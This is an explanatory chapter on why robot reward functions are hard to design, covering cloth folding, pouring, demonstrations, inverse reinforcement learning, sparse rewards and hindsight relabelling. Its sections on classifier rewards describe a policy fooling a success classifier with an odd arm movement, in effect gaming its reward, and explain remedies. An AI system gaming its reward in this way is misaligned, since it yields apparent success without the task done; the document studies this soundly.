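# Why robot rewards are hard to design, and how far demonstrations solve the problem

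## Rewards, demonstrations and the argument that connects them

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A robot tries something, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour so that high scores become more frequent. Somebody has to write that rule, and for many household and factory jobs nobody is sure how. The main alternative is learning from demonstrations, in which a person does the task and an algorithm trains the robot from a recording. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, covers both methods in its part on decision making.

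The usual argument for using demonstrations is that rewards are too hard to design correctly. The strength of that argument depends on what makes rewards hard to design.

### A robot, a towel and a reward

In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Matas, James and Davison (2018) simulated a robot arm that had to lift one side of a large towel on a table and lay it down along a strip of black tape.

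The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: the joint angles, the gripper's position and the position of every part of the cloth. A real robot gets only part of this information, called an observation. Here the observation is a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels plus readings from the robot's own joints and gripper, so the robot can't see a corner tucked under the towel. The action is four numbers, three for the gripper's velocity through space and one for how fast its fingers open or close. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action from its observation.

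The reward function $r$ gives a number to each step. Matas and colleagues set it at 100 when both corners of the lifted side lay within a fixed distance of the tape, and at 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse: it carries information only at rare events, typically success or failure at the end of an attempt. (Some engineers prefer a cost function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Adding up the rewards over an attempt gives the return, in which later rewards usually count for less:

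$$R_0 = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a fold that succeeds at step 100 has a return of about 37, and one that succeeds at step 200 has a return of about 13. Discounting therefore favors faster folds, although the reward function has no term for speed.

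Since the towel never starts in quite the same place twice, the aim of training is a high return on average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, and nothing else enters the formula. If the designer also cares about the cup at the edge of the table, but the reward function has no term for it, then what happens to the cup doesn't count toward the return.

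The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$. Reward and value are easy to confuse. A gripper that holds the towel's edge in mid-air and a gripper that has just closed on nothing both earn a reward of 0, but under a competent policy the value of holding the edge is much higher. A close relative, the Q function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. It satisfies a relation between one step and the next,

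$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), the algorithm from which Matas and colleagues started, trains one network to estimate Q by this relation and a second network, the policy, to choose actions with a high estimate. Credit for a finished fold thus spreads backwards through the estimates, from the release to the lift to the grasp.

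Information about the reward can spread only after a fold has been completed. The robot therefore needs to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. DDPG explores by adding random noise to each action. This is unlikely to fold a towel, because the noise would have to produce a grasp at the edge, a lift, a sweep and a well-placed release in one attempt. In initial experiments, Matas and colleagues found that plain DDPG solved none of their three cloth tasks.

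### What a demonstration contains

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, and what it contains depends on how the person made it. In a hand-guided demonstration, someone moves the robot's arm through the motions of folding a towel while the robot logs its joint angles. In teleoperation, the person steers the robot by remote control, and the log pairs the robot's camera images with the person's commands. Video of someone folding a towel with bare hands is the easiest to collect but takes the most work to use, because it contains no robot actions and a human hand moves differently from a gripper.

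Demonstrations can be awkward to collect by watching people. An early towel-folding system by Balaguer and colleagues learned this way. According to Matas and colleagues, the towel carried reflective markers, and a complex system had to reconstruct the data whenever a marker went out of sight. The demonstrations did speed up reinforcement learning, according to *A Data-Centric Approach For Dual-Arm Robotic Garment Flattening* (2022), though the towels started out flat, which is the easy case.

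Two families of method make use of such recordings.

Imitation trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the person's action as the correct output for each recorded observation, and uses no reward function or trial and error.

Reward learning fits a reward function to human data and then trains a policy to maximise it. When the data are demonstrations, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the algorithm searches for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour near-optimal.

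When a policy is copied from demonstrations, its small errors compound. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) reports this problem with towels, which slipped or wrinkled into states the training data rarely covered. Reward learning long depended on quantities that engineers picked by hand, until methods such as guided cost learning (2016) replaced them with a neural network.

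The names for these methods overlap. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) treats "programming by demonstration", "learning from demonstration" and "imitation learning" as synonyms, and older papers use "apprenticeship learning". Reserving "imitation" for copying actions is useful because copying and reward learning have different problems.

The method Matas and colleagues used fits neither definition. They kept their sparse reward, added 20 demonstrations to the memory the algorithm learns from, and sometimes started an attempt from a state partway through a demonstration, so that the robot only had to complete the rest of the fold. The demonstrations helped the robot find the reward but did not replace it.

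### The argument and where it came from

Stated in full, the argument for learning from demonstrations has five premises.

1. The reward that matches exactly what the designer wants is usually sparse, and sparse rewards are hard to learn from.
2. Denser rewards that people write by hand tend to be wrong.
3. Nobody can write down certain goals, because they rest on judgement.
4. Finding out by trial and error can break things.
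5. A person can show the task more easily than score it.

Therefore the robot should learn from demonstrations.

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem of working backwards from behaviour to reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated it mathematically and named two uses: learning skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system optimises. They also identified the central obstacle, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

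Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004) based an argument about engineering on this mathematics in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a highway driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the curb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function for "driving well" needs a weight for each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could set the weights with any confidence. They wrote that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. People teach young adults to drive by showing them how, rather than by specifying a reward function.

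This version of the argument is narrower than the five premises. It rests mainly on the reward being hard to write and the task being easy to show, and it leaves out sparse rewards and broken hardware. It also depends on the designer already knowing what matters. Abbeel and Ng assumed a reward of the form $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and only the weights $w$ are unknown. This suits a driver who cannot say how heavily to penalize a lane change, but it is much less help to someone who recognizes a neat fold on sight and cannot say what makes it neat, because that person has no list of features to start from.

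The evidence was also thin. Abbeel and Ng appealed to conversations with engineers in industry and to their own work with several robots. This testimony is useful, but it doesn't measure how long it takes to write a good reward compared with recording good demonstrations. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues later applied the idea to a robotic car in a parking lot in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (2008). They inferred the trade-offs between different costs from a few demonstrated trajectories, and they too said that demonstrating is often much easier.

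Most work before Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper simply copied the expert's actions. Abbeel and Ng argued for learning the reward instead, on the grounds that the field of reinforcement learning rests on the idea that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. If that idea is right, a robot that has the reward can work out what to do in traffic the expert never met. *The Past and Present of Imitation Learning* (2020) holds that the 2004 paper presented its method as different from copying and did not claim it was better, which slightly understates the paper's case.

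The argument has a logical gap. Four of its premises are objections to reinforcement learning, but its conclusion, "learn from demonstrations", covers methods that those objections affect differently. For example, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, warns that exploratory actions can damage the robot and its surroundings. Behaviour cloning avoids this danger during training. Reward learning alone does not, because the robot still has to practise against the reward it has inferred, in simulation where possible and otherwise on the real arm. The survey also points out that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well a copied policy can perform, and that exceeding this limit requires a criterion to measure and optimise. Such a criterion is a reward, so a designer who chose imitation to avoid rewards may still need one.

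Demonstrations are also not always necessary. The robot in *Learning Arbitrary-Goal Fabric Folding with One Hour of Real Robot Experience* (2020) learned to fold fabric to match a goal image from sparse rewards, with no demonstrations, simulation or reward engineering. It chose from a discrete set of top-down folds, so it was presumably far more likely to succeed by chance than an arm that must set its velocity at every instant. The result shows that sparse rewards can work for cloth folding, but it is little evidence that they would work when the robot must control its velocity continuously.

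### Stating, measuring and learning from a reward

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "reward specification" for the act of providing a learner with a reward function, and remarks that many researchers never face the problem because they work on benchmarks that already include a reward. The term covers more than one difficulty. People may be unable to state the reward, there may be no way to measure it, or the robot may be unable to learn from it. People who say that rewards are hard may mean any of these, and a task can have one of these difficulties without another.

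A reward is a rule that ranks behaviour as the designer would. One line is enough to state it for the fold at the tape, but not for driving. Abbeel and Ng noted that the goal of driving may be easy to state in English (perhaps as the driver's "personal happiness"), but a learning algorithm needs it as a function of the states. *Learning to Manipulate Deformable Objects without Demonstrations* (2019) presents a method for training cloth-handling policies from scratch by reinforcement learning and demonstrates the result on a real robot, but it still lists the reward among the additional challenges of folding a T-shirt.

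Rewards are also limited in principle. Google DeepMind (2021) asked whether a reward function can always convey a task to a learner, and showed that some tasks cannot be conveyed if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a laundry accepts towels folded in halves or in thirds, as long as they all match, and the reward depends on one towel at a time. For an all-halves pile and an all-thirds pile to both earn the maximum, the two folds must score equally well on every towel, so a mixed pile earns the maximum too. Adding the earlier towels to the state fixes this case, but only if the designer foresees the problem.

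A reward also has to be based on something the robot can measure. Matas and colleagues could read the position of each corner from the simulator. On a real table, a camera has to find the corners, or the designer has to settle for something a camera can find. *SimEX* (2026), a study with a set of towel tasks, counts one half-fold task as a success when the towel's footprint is at most 62% of its flat size along one axis, a condition that a crumpled heap can meet. A stricter test for another half fold requires the other side to keep at least 78% of its flat length and the towel to lie flat, and it rejects piles.

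A learned reward function can fail in less obvious ways. Robohub's *end to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward function was a classifier, a network trained to recognise success. The robot found a peculiar arm movement that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, even though the object was not on the marker. The goal was stated correctly, but the classifier had never been trained on failures of that kind.

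The tape fold under plain DDPG failed only at the learning step. The designers could state the reward in a sentence and the simulator could measure it exactly, but the robot still learned nothing useful.

These failures need different fixes. When the reward is sound but the robot cannot learn from it, the designer can keep the reward and use demonstrations to reach the first successes. When the measurement is at fault, better sensors or a better classifier may help more than any number of demonstrated folds. When nobody can state the goal, human data have to replace the reward itself, and the case for imitation or reward learning is strongest. The premise about hand-written rewards comes from confusing these failures. A designer whose robot cannot learn from a sparse reward adds terms for progress along the way, such as the distance from corner to tape, which changes the goal the reward defines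 in order to make learning easier.

The danger of trial and error does not fit any of these categories, because the damage comes from the attempts themselves. Even with a flawless reward, a robot can tear the towel or strain its own wrist while learning.

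## What a reward for folding cloth or pouring would have to measure

A folded towel should end up as a flat, even stack, and a pour should put the right amount of liquid in the cup and none on the table. Both goals are easy to state in words, and most of the difficulty is in computing a score for them from sensor readings.

### Three candidate scores for a fold

Covered area is the simplest candidate. An overhead camera photographs the table, software picks out the cloth by its colour, and the score is the number of cloth pixels divided by the number the cloth fills when flat. Delehelle, Chen and Caldwell (2026), in *Disentangling perception and reasoning for improving data efficiency in learning cloth manipulation*, trained a policy to flatten a square cloth with covered area as the reward. They call this reward "very lossy", since a cloth can take many shapes that cover the same area. In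 their simulation, an attempt ends once the cloth covers 95% of its maximum area. A corner tucked under along 31% of each adjoining edge hides only $0.31^2/2 \approx 4.8\%$ of the cloth, so a cloth folded this way would pass.

The area a cloth covers is a decent score for unfolding. *A Dataset and Benchmark for Robotic Cloth Unfolding Grasp Selection* (2025), which documents a robot competition, reports that this area generally matches people's idea of well-unfolded cloth. Area is a much worse score for folding, because folding and crumpling both shrink it. A crumpled heap can therefore pass one of the half-fold tests in *SimEX*.

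For a half fold, the designer could instead measure how far each lifted corner is from the corner it should land on. On a real table, however, the lifted corners of a finished half fold hide the other two from the camera. *UniFolding* (2023) attributes some failures of an earlier folding system to poor predictions of such landmarks on garments with complex textures. Corner distance also ignores the cloth between the corners, so it is zero when all four match, even if the cloth has bunched into a ridge.

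Checking every point on the cloth would expose the ridge, but *DeFNet* (2023) reports that the exact position of each point is hard to obtain on real fabric. The usual substitute is overlap with a target outline, or intersection over union (IoU). If $A$ is the area inside the cloth's outline and $B$ the area inside the outline of a good fold, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) compares a folded cloth with a target shape by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, and an overhead camera is enough to compute the score. *Learning Efficient Robotic Garment Manipulation with Standardization* (2025) counts a real-world fold as a success if its IoU with a human demonstrator's fold exceeds 0.8. If the same threshold were applied to a 60 cm towel meant to be folded in half, a fold that left the top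 edge 14 cm short of the bottom edge would pass. The towel would be 37 cm long instead of 30, giving an IoU of $30/37 \approx 0.81$, though most people would fold it again.

Raising the threshold does not solve this, because good folds can also score low. The four-step folds in *DeFNet* average 0.826, although the towels closely resemble their goals. Hidden layers are a worse problem. *Learning Fabric Manipulation in the Real World with Human Videos* (2022) notes that IoU measures only the silhouette, not the internal layers or the 3D shape, so a fold with a crumpled lower layer under a smooth upper one can score 1. *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022) adds a penalty for visible edges and wrinkles, which helps only with the top layer.

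A designer could also combine several scores. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ClothDojo*, did this in a simulator, where they knew the position of every point on the garment. Since a garment can be folded well in many ways, they did not compare the result with a single template. Their score adds up how compact the bundle is, how flat, how rectangular on top, how much the layers overlap and how close it lies to the table. They fitted the weights to examples, with folds that people had finished as the good cases and a robot's unfinished attempts as the bad ones. On garments left out of the fitting, the score reached 85.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good and on bad folds. So even with perfect measurements, Huang and colleagues needed human examples to define a finished fold, and their score still misjudged about one case in seven. (People may also disagree about what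 counts as neat, which no sensor can fix.)

### Why a robot cannot simply track the cloth

All three scores would improve if the robot knew the full state of the cloth. A rigid box's full state takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. The simulated cloth of Delehelle and colleagues takes 4,800, because each of its 1,600 points has three coordinates.

A camera can't recover most of these numbers because the cloth hides parts of itself. In their review *Data-Driven Robotic Manipulation of Cloth-like Deformable Objects*, Kadi and Terzić (2023) attribute this severe self-occlusion to the cloth's many degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move. This range of movement also makes the hidden parts hard to infer, since a slightly different grasp can produce a quite different pile.

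Several depth cameras can reconstruct the full shape of a hanging cloth, as can one camera if the cloth is slowly rotated. According to *Learning to unfold cloth* (Rome, James and Ramamoorthy, 2026), this can take up to a minute, and any disturbance to the cloth makes the reconstruction obsolete. That might do for scoring one finished fold, but not for a reward that has to arrive several times a second while the robot is pulling on the cloth.

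### Scoring a pour

A pouring reward needs more terms than a folding reward, but each is a physical quantity. The source cup should stay upright until it is over the target, the liquid should not gush, the target should fill to the right level, and nothing should land on the table:

$$r = -w_1\,\text{early tilt} - w_2\,\text{excess flow} - w_3\,|m_{\text{cup}} - m_{\text{goal}}| - w_4\, m_{\text{spilled}}$$

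Here $m$ stands for a mass of liquid and the weights $w$ set how much each fault matters.

The robot can calculate the source cup's position and tilt from the joint sensors in its arm, as long as the cup does not slip in the grip, so the first term needs no new sensor. The other three terms depend on the liquid, which the joint sensors do not measure. If the robot repeats exactly the same motion with a full cup and then an empty one, the joint readings are identical, even though only the full cup fills the glass.

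A force sensor in the robot's wrist can detect liquid leaving the jug, because the jug becomes lighter. *Pouring by Feel* (2023) cites a robot that learned to pour drinks from human demonstrations with only this kind of feedback. But the sensor's reading is the same whether the liquid lands in the cup or on the table.

The obvious way to measure a pour is to put the cup on a scale. *FlowVLA* (2026) uses an electronic scale accurate to 0.1 g that gives ten readings a second. The robot also has a wrist force sensor, so in principle one could calculate the spill by subtracting the mass that reached the scale from the mass that left the jug. *FlowVLA* uses the scale only for training and evaluation, and the trained robot pours without it. This makes sense because a reward has to be measurable while the robot learns, but the policy should need only the sensors the robot will have in the kitchen.

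A camera can estimate the volume of liquid when there is no scale. Water is hard to see in a colour image, so in *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids* (2016), Schenck and Fox heated it and filmed it with a thermal camera. They used the thermal images to label the water and train a network to find it in ordinary colour images. Using the resulting volume estimates, a simple feedback controller came within 38 ml of the target on average. *Perceiving and Reasoning About Liquids Using Fully Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports the same average error over 30 pours checked against a scale, with targets between 100 and 300 ml, and describes it as about right for cooking but too coarse for a laboratory.

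A robot can measure the volume it pours and still pour inaccurately. In *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (2020), a robot with live volume readings missed the target volume by an average of 3.71 ml with a red cup and about 48 ml with a wine bottle.

Pouring is weaker evidence than cloth folding that rewards are hard to measure, because a kitchen scale can measure the most important term in the reward for pouring. *FlowVLA* still trains on 758 remote-controlled demonstrations with the coffee pot alone, so the case for demonstrations in pouring needs another reason, such as how hard the skill is to discover or the mess that trial and error makes.

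### A published folding reward and its observer

*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to take a T-shirt out of a basket, flatten it and fold it. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a large pre-trained network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. The reward is 0 for a neatly folded shirt, −1 for every step before that, and $-C_{\text{fail}}$ for any fault on a list. The right-hand column below gives the sensor or observer that could plausibly detect each event.

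| Event | Reward | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt neatly folded | 0 | A person looking at the result |
| Ordinary step | −1 | A clock |
| Gripper closes on nothing | $-C_{\text{fail}}$ | Finger position, though thin cloth leaves almost no gap; a touch sensor or a person |
| Gripper picks up several layers | $-C_{\text{fail}}$ | A touch sensor or a person |
| Repeated shaking | $-C_{\text{fail}}$ | Joint records, plus a rule separating shaking from a useful flick |
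| Folding starts before the shirt is flat | $-C_{\text{fail}}$ | A person, or a program that recognises both stages |
| Shirt flattened again during folding | $-C_{\text{fail}}$ | The same |
| Arm hits the table | $-C_{\text{fail}}$ | Force or torque sensors |
| 10,000 steps pass | $-C_{\text{fail}}$ | A clock |

The robot loses 1 point at every step, so the penalty for failure must be large enough to outweigh the points saved by stopping early. If a collision only ended the attempt, the robot could score better by hitting the table at once than by folding for a thousand steps. Yang and colleagues remove this incentive by setting the penalty, $C_{\text{fail}}$, to the average length of an attempt. With their discount factor of 0.99, the points lost to steps total at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, even if an attempt never ends, so any penalty above 100 makes every fault score lower than every neat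 fold. The average attempt is longer than 100 steps, because 100 steps take just over three seconds at 30 actions a second and folding a shirt takes longer.

The arithmetic is sound, but someone has to notice the faults, and Yang and colleagues describe no automatic detector for them. A person watches the robot and takes over by remote control after a recoverable mistake, and the outcome of each attempt determines its reward. Much of the published reward function is, in effect, instructions for a human observer. Yang and colleagues name this reliance on human supervision as a current limitation.

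The method raised the success rate in laundry trials from 15% for the initial behaviour-cloned policy to 58.7% for the final one. Much of this gain came from the extra data, because behaviour cloning on the successful attempts and human corrections reached 43% without any estimate of return. Using the reward to rank actions therefore added closer to 16 percentage points than the full 44.

### Training where everything is measurable

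One way to address these problems is to train in a simulator. It stores the position of every point on the simulated cloth, so it can compute any of the scores exactly, and no real arm or shirt is at risk.

Delehelle and colleagues trained their flattening policy this way without demonstrations, starting from 6.5 million recorded moves, most of them random. Since a real camera cannot supply the 4,800 numbers that the policy relied on, they rendered simulated cloths as realistic images and trained a second network to estimate the first network's score for each possible move from the image alone. They measured improvement as the increase in the cloth's covered area divided by the largest increase still possible. In simulation the original policy averaged 0.846. On a real arm the camera-based copy averaged 0.523, compared with 0.349 for random moves and 0.683 for an earlier method that used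 a different gripper and scene. Training on the exact reward clearly helped, but much of the benefit did not carry over to the real arm.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation*, did better. Their robot picks up a crumpled garment at one point, spins it so that it opens out, and lets go. The spin consists of several short stretches, and the reward for stretch $k$ is

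$$r_k = w_\Delta\,\Delta C_k - w_a \lVert a_k \rVert^2 - w_b B_k + \text{(a final term after the last stretch)}$$

where $\Delta C_k$ is the gain in coverage, kept within fixed bounds. The other two terms penalise large adjustments $a_k$ and commands that reach the robot's limits, $B_k$. After training entirely in simulation, the robot unfolded eight unfamiliar real garments with a success rate of 75.6%. Reinforcement learning had a small job here, though. The designers supplied the spinning motion, a separately trained network chose the grasp, and the policy adjusted only the speed and the length of the spin.

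In the experiments by Rome and colleagues, a cloth hangs from one corner and the robot has to grasp another part and pull it open. The reward is the cloth's surface area as a share of its maximum, minus a penalty for time. A robot can increase that area by stretching the fabric, so Rome and colleagues forbade any pull beyond a set strain. The policy opened real towels, dishcloths, facecloths and pillowcases in 74% of 100 trials, with no further training. It had also learned from demonstrations, which Rome and colleagues call essential, though a script produced them rather than a person.

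All three studies are about flattening or unfolding cloth, where the area the cloth covers is close to what people want. They are much weaker evidence about folding. For that task, Huang and colleagues used human demonstrations and a score fitted to human examples, even in a simulator.

The simulated cloth can also be wrong. In 2023 Kadi and Terzić found that none of the simulators they reviewed could model the interaction between cloth and gripper. When Matas and colleagues simulated their towels, the robot's fingers either passed through the cloth or pushed it away, so the researchers attached the cloth to the fingers with artificial anchors and made 5% of grasps fail on purpose. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a prizewinning competition entry, describes three months of work in simulation followed by a little over a week to transfer the policy to a real robot. Direct transfer failed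 because the cameras, the robot's mechanics and the behaviour of the garments differed too much from the simulation. In *Instant-Fold* (2026), the edges of a stiff garment stuck out where the simulated cloth would have drooped.

*FoldNet++* (2026) defines a neat fold by distances between landmarks in simulation and by human experts' judgment on the real robot. A robot trained on the simulator's exact reward therefore can't use that reward to keep improving at a customer's table, because nothing there computes it.

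### Recognising success from pictures

Someone who cannot write a test for a well-draped tablecloth can still recognise one in a photograph. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, built a reward on this ability. In the basic version, a person supplies images of success and failure, and a classifier $g$ learns to tell them apart. The robot's reward for reaching a state with camera image $s$ is then

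$$r(s) = \log p_g(y=1 \mid s),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to success.

A policy can fool this classifier without doing the task, as the object-pushing robot described by Robohub did. The classifier is reliable only for images similar to those it learned from, and reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. Sooner or later the robot finds an odd arm position that isn't covered by the labelled images but happens to get a high probability. The robot is rewarded for that position, so it goes there more often. Adding failure images helps only if they cover every mistake the robot might discover.

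Singh and colleagues combined two remedies, one of which is to ask a person. At regular intervals, the algorithm picks the image that the classifier has given the highest success probability since the last question. The person answers yes or no to whether it shows success, and the classifier learns from the answer. Asking about the most uncertain image, a common recommendation in active learning (the study of which examples are worth labelling), worked less well. The policy moves towards high scores, so the harmful errors are failures that the classifier scores as successes, and these are among the top-scoring images.

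The other remedy, VICE, treats images from the robot's own attempts as failures and keeps training the classifier to separate them from the person's examples of success. When the policy settles on a misleading arm position, images of that position fill the failure set and the position's score drops. Real successes end up in the failure set too, but the person's examples push their scores back up. The combined method adds any image that the person confirms as a success to those examples.

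In the draping task, the robot held a cloth above a box and had to lay it over the box without wrinkles. Singh and colleagues provided 80 images of success and answered 50 questions during about four hours of practice. The robot then succeeded in all ten test trials, compared with none when it used the basic classifier. They also tried a reward that needs no camera, based on the distance from the gripper to its correct final position. With this reward, the robot moved its gripper straight to the right place but left the box undraped.

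Either VICE or questions alone was enough for draping. Putting a book into a free slot on a shelf was harder. The combined method succeeded in every trial, VICE alone in 60%, and questions alone in none.

These results suggest that demonstrations are not always necessary when a reward is hard to write. Singh and colleagues had no formula for a draped cloth and recorded no demonstrations. The only human data they needed were pictures of the finished result and some yes-or-no answers. They argue that these are often much easier to provide than demonstrations, which seems right, at least for people who have never steered a robot arm.

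The approach needs a camera view that shows whether the task succeeded. Like IoU, a classifier that uses an overhead view has trouble detecting a crumpled lower layer in a folded shirt, and no single image can show that the robot shook the shirt five times. Draping a cloth that is already in the gripper is also much simpler than taking a shirt out of a basket and folding it.

Surprisingly, the combined method, with its learned reward, was far more successful than an exact reward for success in simulated tests of opening a door and picking up a ball. The exact reward failed in most training runs. The classifier's probability often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, so the robot gets some guidance before it first succeeds.

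## Sparse rewards and why a robot rarely finds them

An exact reward for success gives a robot no guidance until it first succeeds, and an untrained robot may never succeed. This kind of reward failed in most of Singh and colleagues' simulated runs.

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) uses the strictest definition of a sparse reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Many robot papers use −1 and 0 instead, which gives the robot no more guidance before its first success. Mu and colleagues call a reward semi-sparse if it rises with each stage of the task. For example, a robot opening a cabinet would score more once it has grasped the handle, and more again once the door is open wide enough.

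Sparsity and delay are separate properties of a reward. Suppose a person grades each fold from 0 to 100 after the robot finishes. The reward is delayed, because the grade comes long after the grasp that decided the result. But it is hardly sparse, because a bad fold scores more than a terrible one, so the robot can learn from its first two attempts. A robot that has to find the one working button out of a thousand has a different problem. It gets its reward immediately, but almost every press earns nothing. A reward given only for a successful fold is usually both sparse and delayed.

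A noisy reward gives different scores to the same behaviour, for instance because a camera misreads a fold in poor light. A sparse reward can be free of such errors and still make training noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses this problem in language models, which researchers also train on success or failure. If only one attempt in a batch succeeds, the algorithm has to estimate how to improve the model from that one example, which may include things the model did by accident.

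### Why learning stalls

Training by trial and error depends on comparing attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, does this in a particularly simple way. The model makes $K$ attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

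If all the attempts fail, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy doesn't change. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) calls this an all-fail group. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. *I-SDPO* (2026) puts this at 18.5% for groups of 16 when $p$ is 0.1, and at 0.3% when $p$ is 0.3. When $p$ is 0.001, the same formula gives 98.4%, so nearly all the practice is wasted.

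DDPG, the algorithm that Matas and colleagues tried in their towel experiments, does not compare attempts in groups, but it also fails to learn if every stored reward is 0. Its estimate of Q settles at 0 for every action in every state, which gives no indication of how to improve the policy.

Even after the first success, it is hard to work out which actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. At 30 actions a second, a two-minute fold has 3,600 actions and only one reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. For a robot, this would mean that an idle wave of the arm is reinforced as much as the grasp that made the fold possible. The two can be separated only over many attempts, because nearly every success includes a good grasp and few include the same idle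 wave.

DDPG passes credit backwards through its estimates of Q. If it kept those estimates in a table, each update would carry the reward back one step, so the reward would need at least 3,600 updates to reach the start of the fold. Discounting also weakens the signal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 1,000 steps ahead adds only about 0.00004 to the current value estimate.

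### How long a robot waits for its first success

Suppose a task takes ten choices in a row. Each choice has four options, only one of which is right, and the robot gets a reward only if all ten choices are right. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

On average it needs about 1.05 million attempts to succeed once, which takes two years at one attempt a minute.

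If the robot has copied a person well enough to get each choice right 80% of the time, its chance of success is $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, or about 11%, and its first success comes after nine or ten minutes on average. That robot is too unreliable for practical use, but it is an excellent starting point for reinforcement learning. Even a much worse copy would help. A robot that gets each choice right 50% of the time succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, or about once every 17 hours.

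Demonstrations help with sparse rewards by making the robot receive the reward more often while it is learning, without changing the reward or the best policy.

The gap widens quickly as the task gets longer. With 20 choices, random trying takes two million years on average, while a copy that gets each choice right 80% of the time still succeeds about once in 87 attempts. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) make the general point that finding a reward gets exponentially harder with the length of the task and the number of dimensions in each action.

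With a semi-sparse reward, the robot would earn a point for each right choice. If it kept the choices that worked, it would need about four tries to find each one, or about 40 in all. But the designer has to know the stages of the task in advance, and rewarding progress can mislead a robot.

Real tasks are easier than this example in some ways, since many different motions will fold a towel and a robot can often recover from a poor grasp. But the robot also has to pick several continuous numbers at every step instead of one of four options, which makes the task harder.

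### Relabelling failures as successes

A robot that misses its target has still moved the object somewhere. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this observation into a training method, HER, that needs no human demonstrations in its basic form. The policy takes a goal as an extra input, such as the position where a box should end up. Training then repeats four steps:

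1. Pick a goal $g$, and let the robot try to push the box there.
2. Suppose the box stops at a different point, $g'$. Store every step of the attempt with the goal $g$ and a reward of −1.
3. Store a second copy of every step with $g'$ in place of $g$, and recompute the rewards. In this copy the final step earns 0, the reward for success, because the box is at $g'$.
4. Train the policy and the estimate of Q on both copies.

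The second copy is valid data because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the box responds to them. As the robot learns to reach more points, the network can generalise to goals the robot has never reached.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested this on a program that had to turn one string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits. With HER, it succeeded with 50 bits, which allow about $10^{15}$ possible strings. They then simulated a robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG solved none of these tasks alone but solved all of them almost perfectly with HER. After retraining to handle errors in the box's estimated position, the lifting policy succeeded in all five trials on a real arm.

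For the lifting task, however, half of the training attempts began with the box already in the gripper, because Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train the policy any other way. They later found that they could stop doing this if some of the goals lay on the table. When Nair and colleagues tested HER without starting any attempts with the box in the gripper, it failed completely at lifting. A robot that never grasps the box collects only examples of the box on the table, and it cannot learn to lift by relabelling them.

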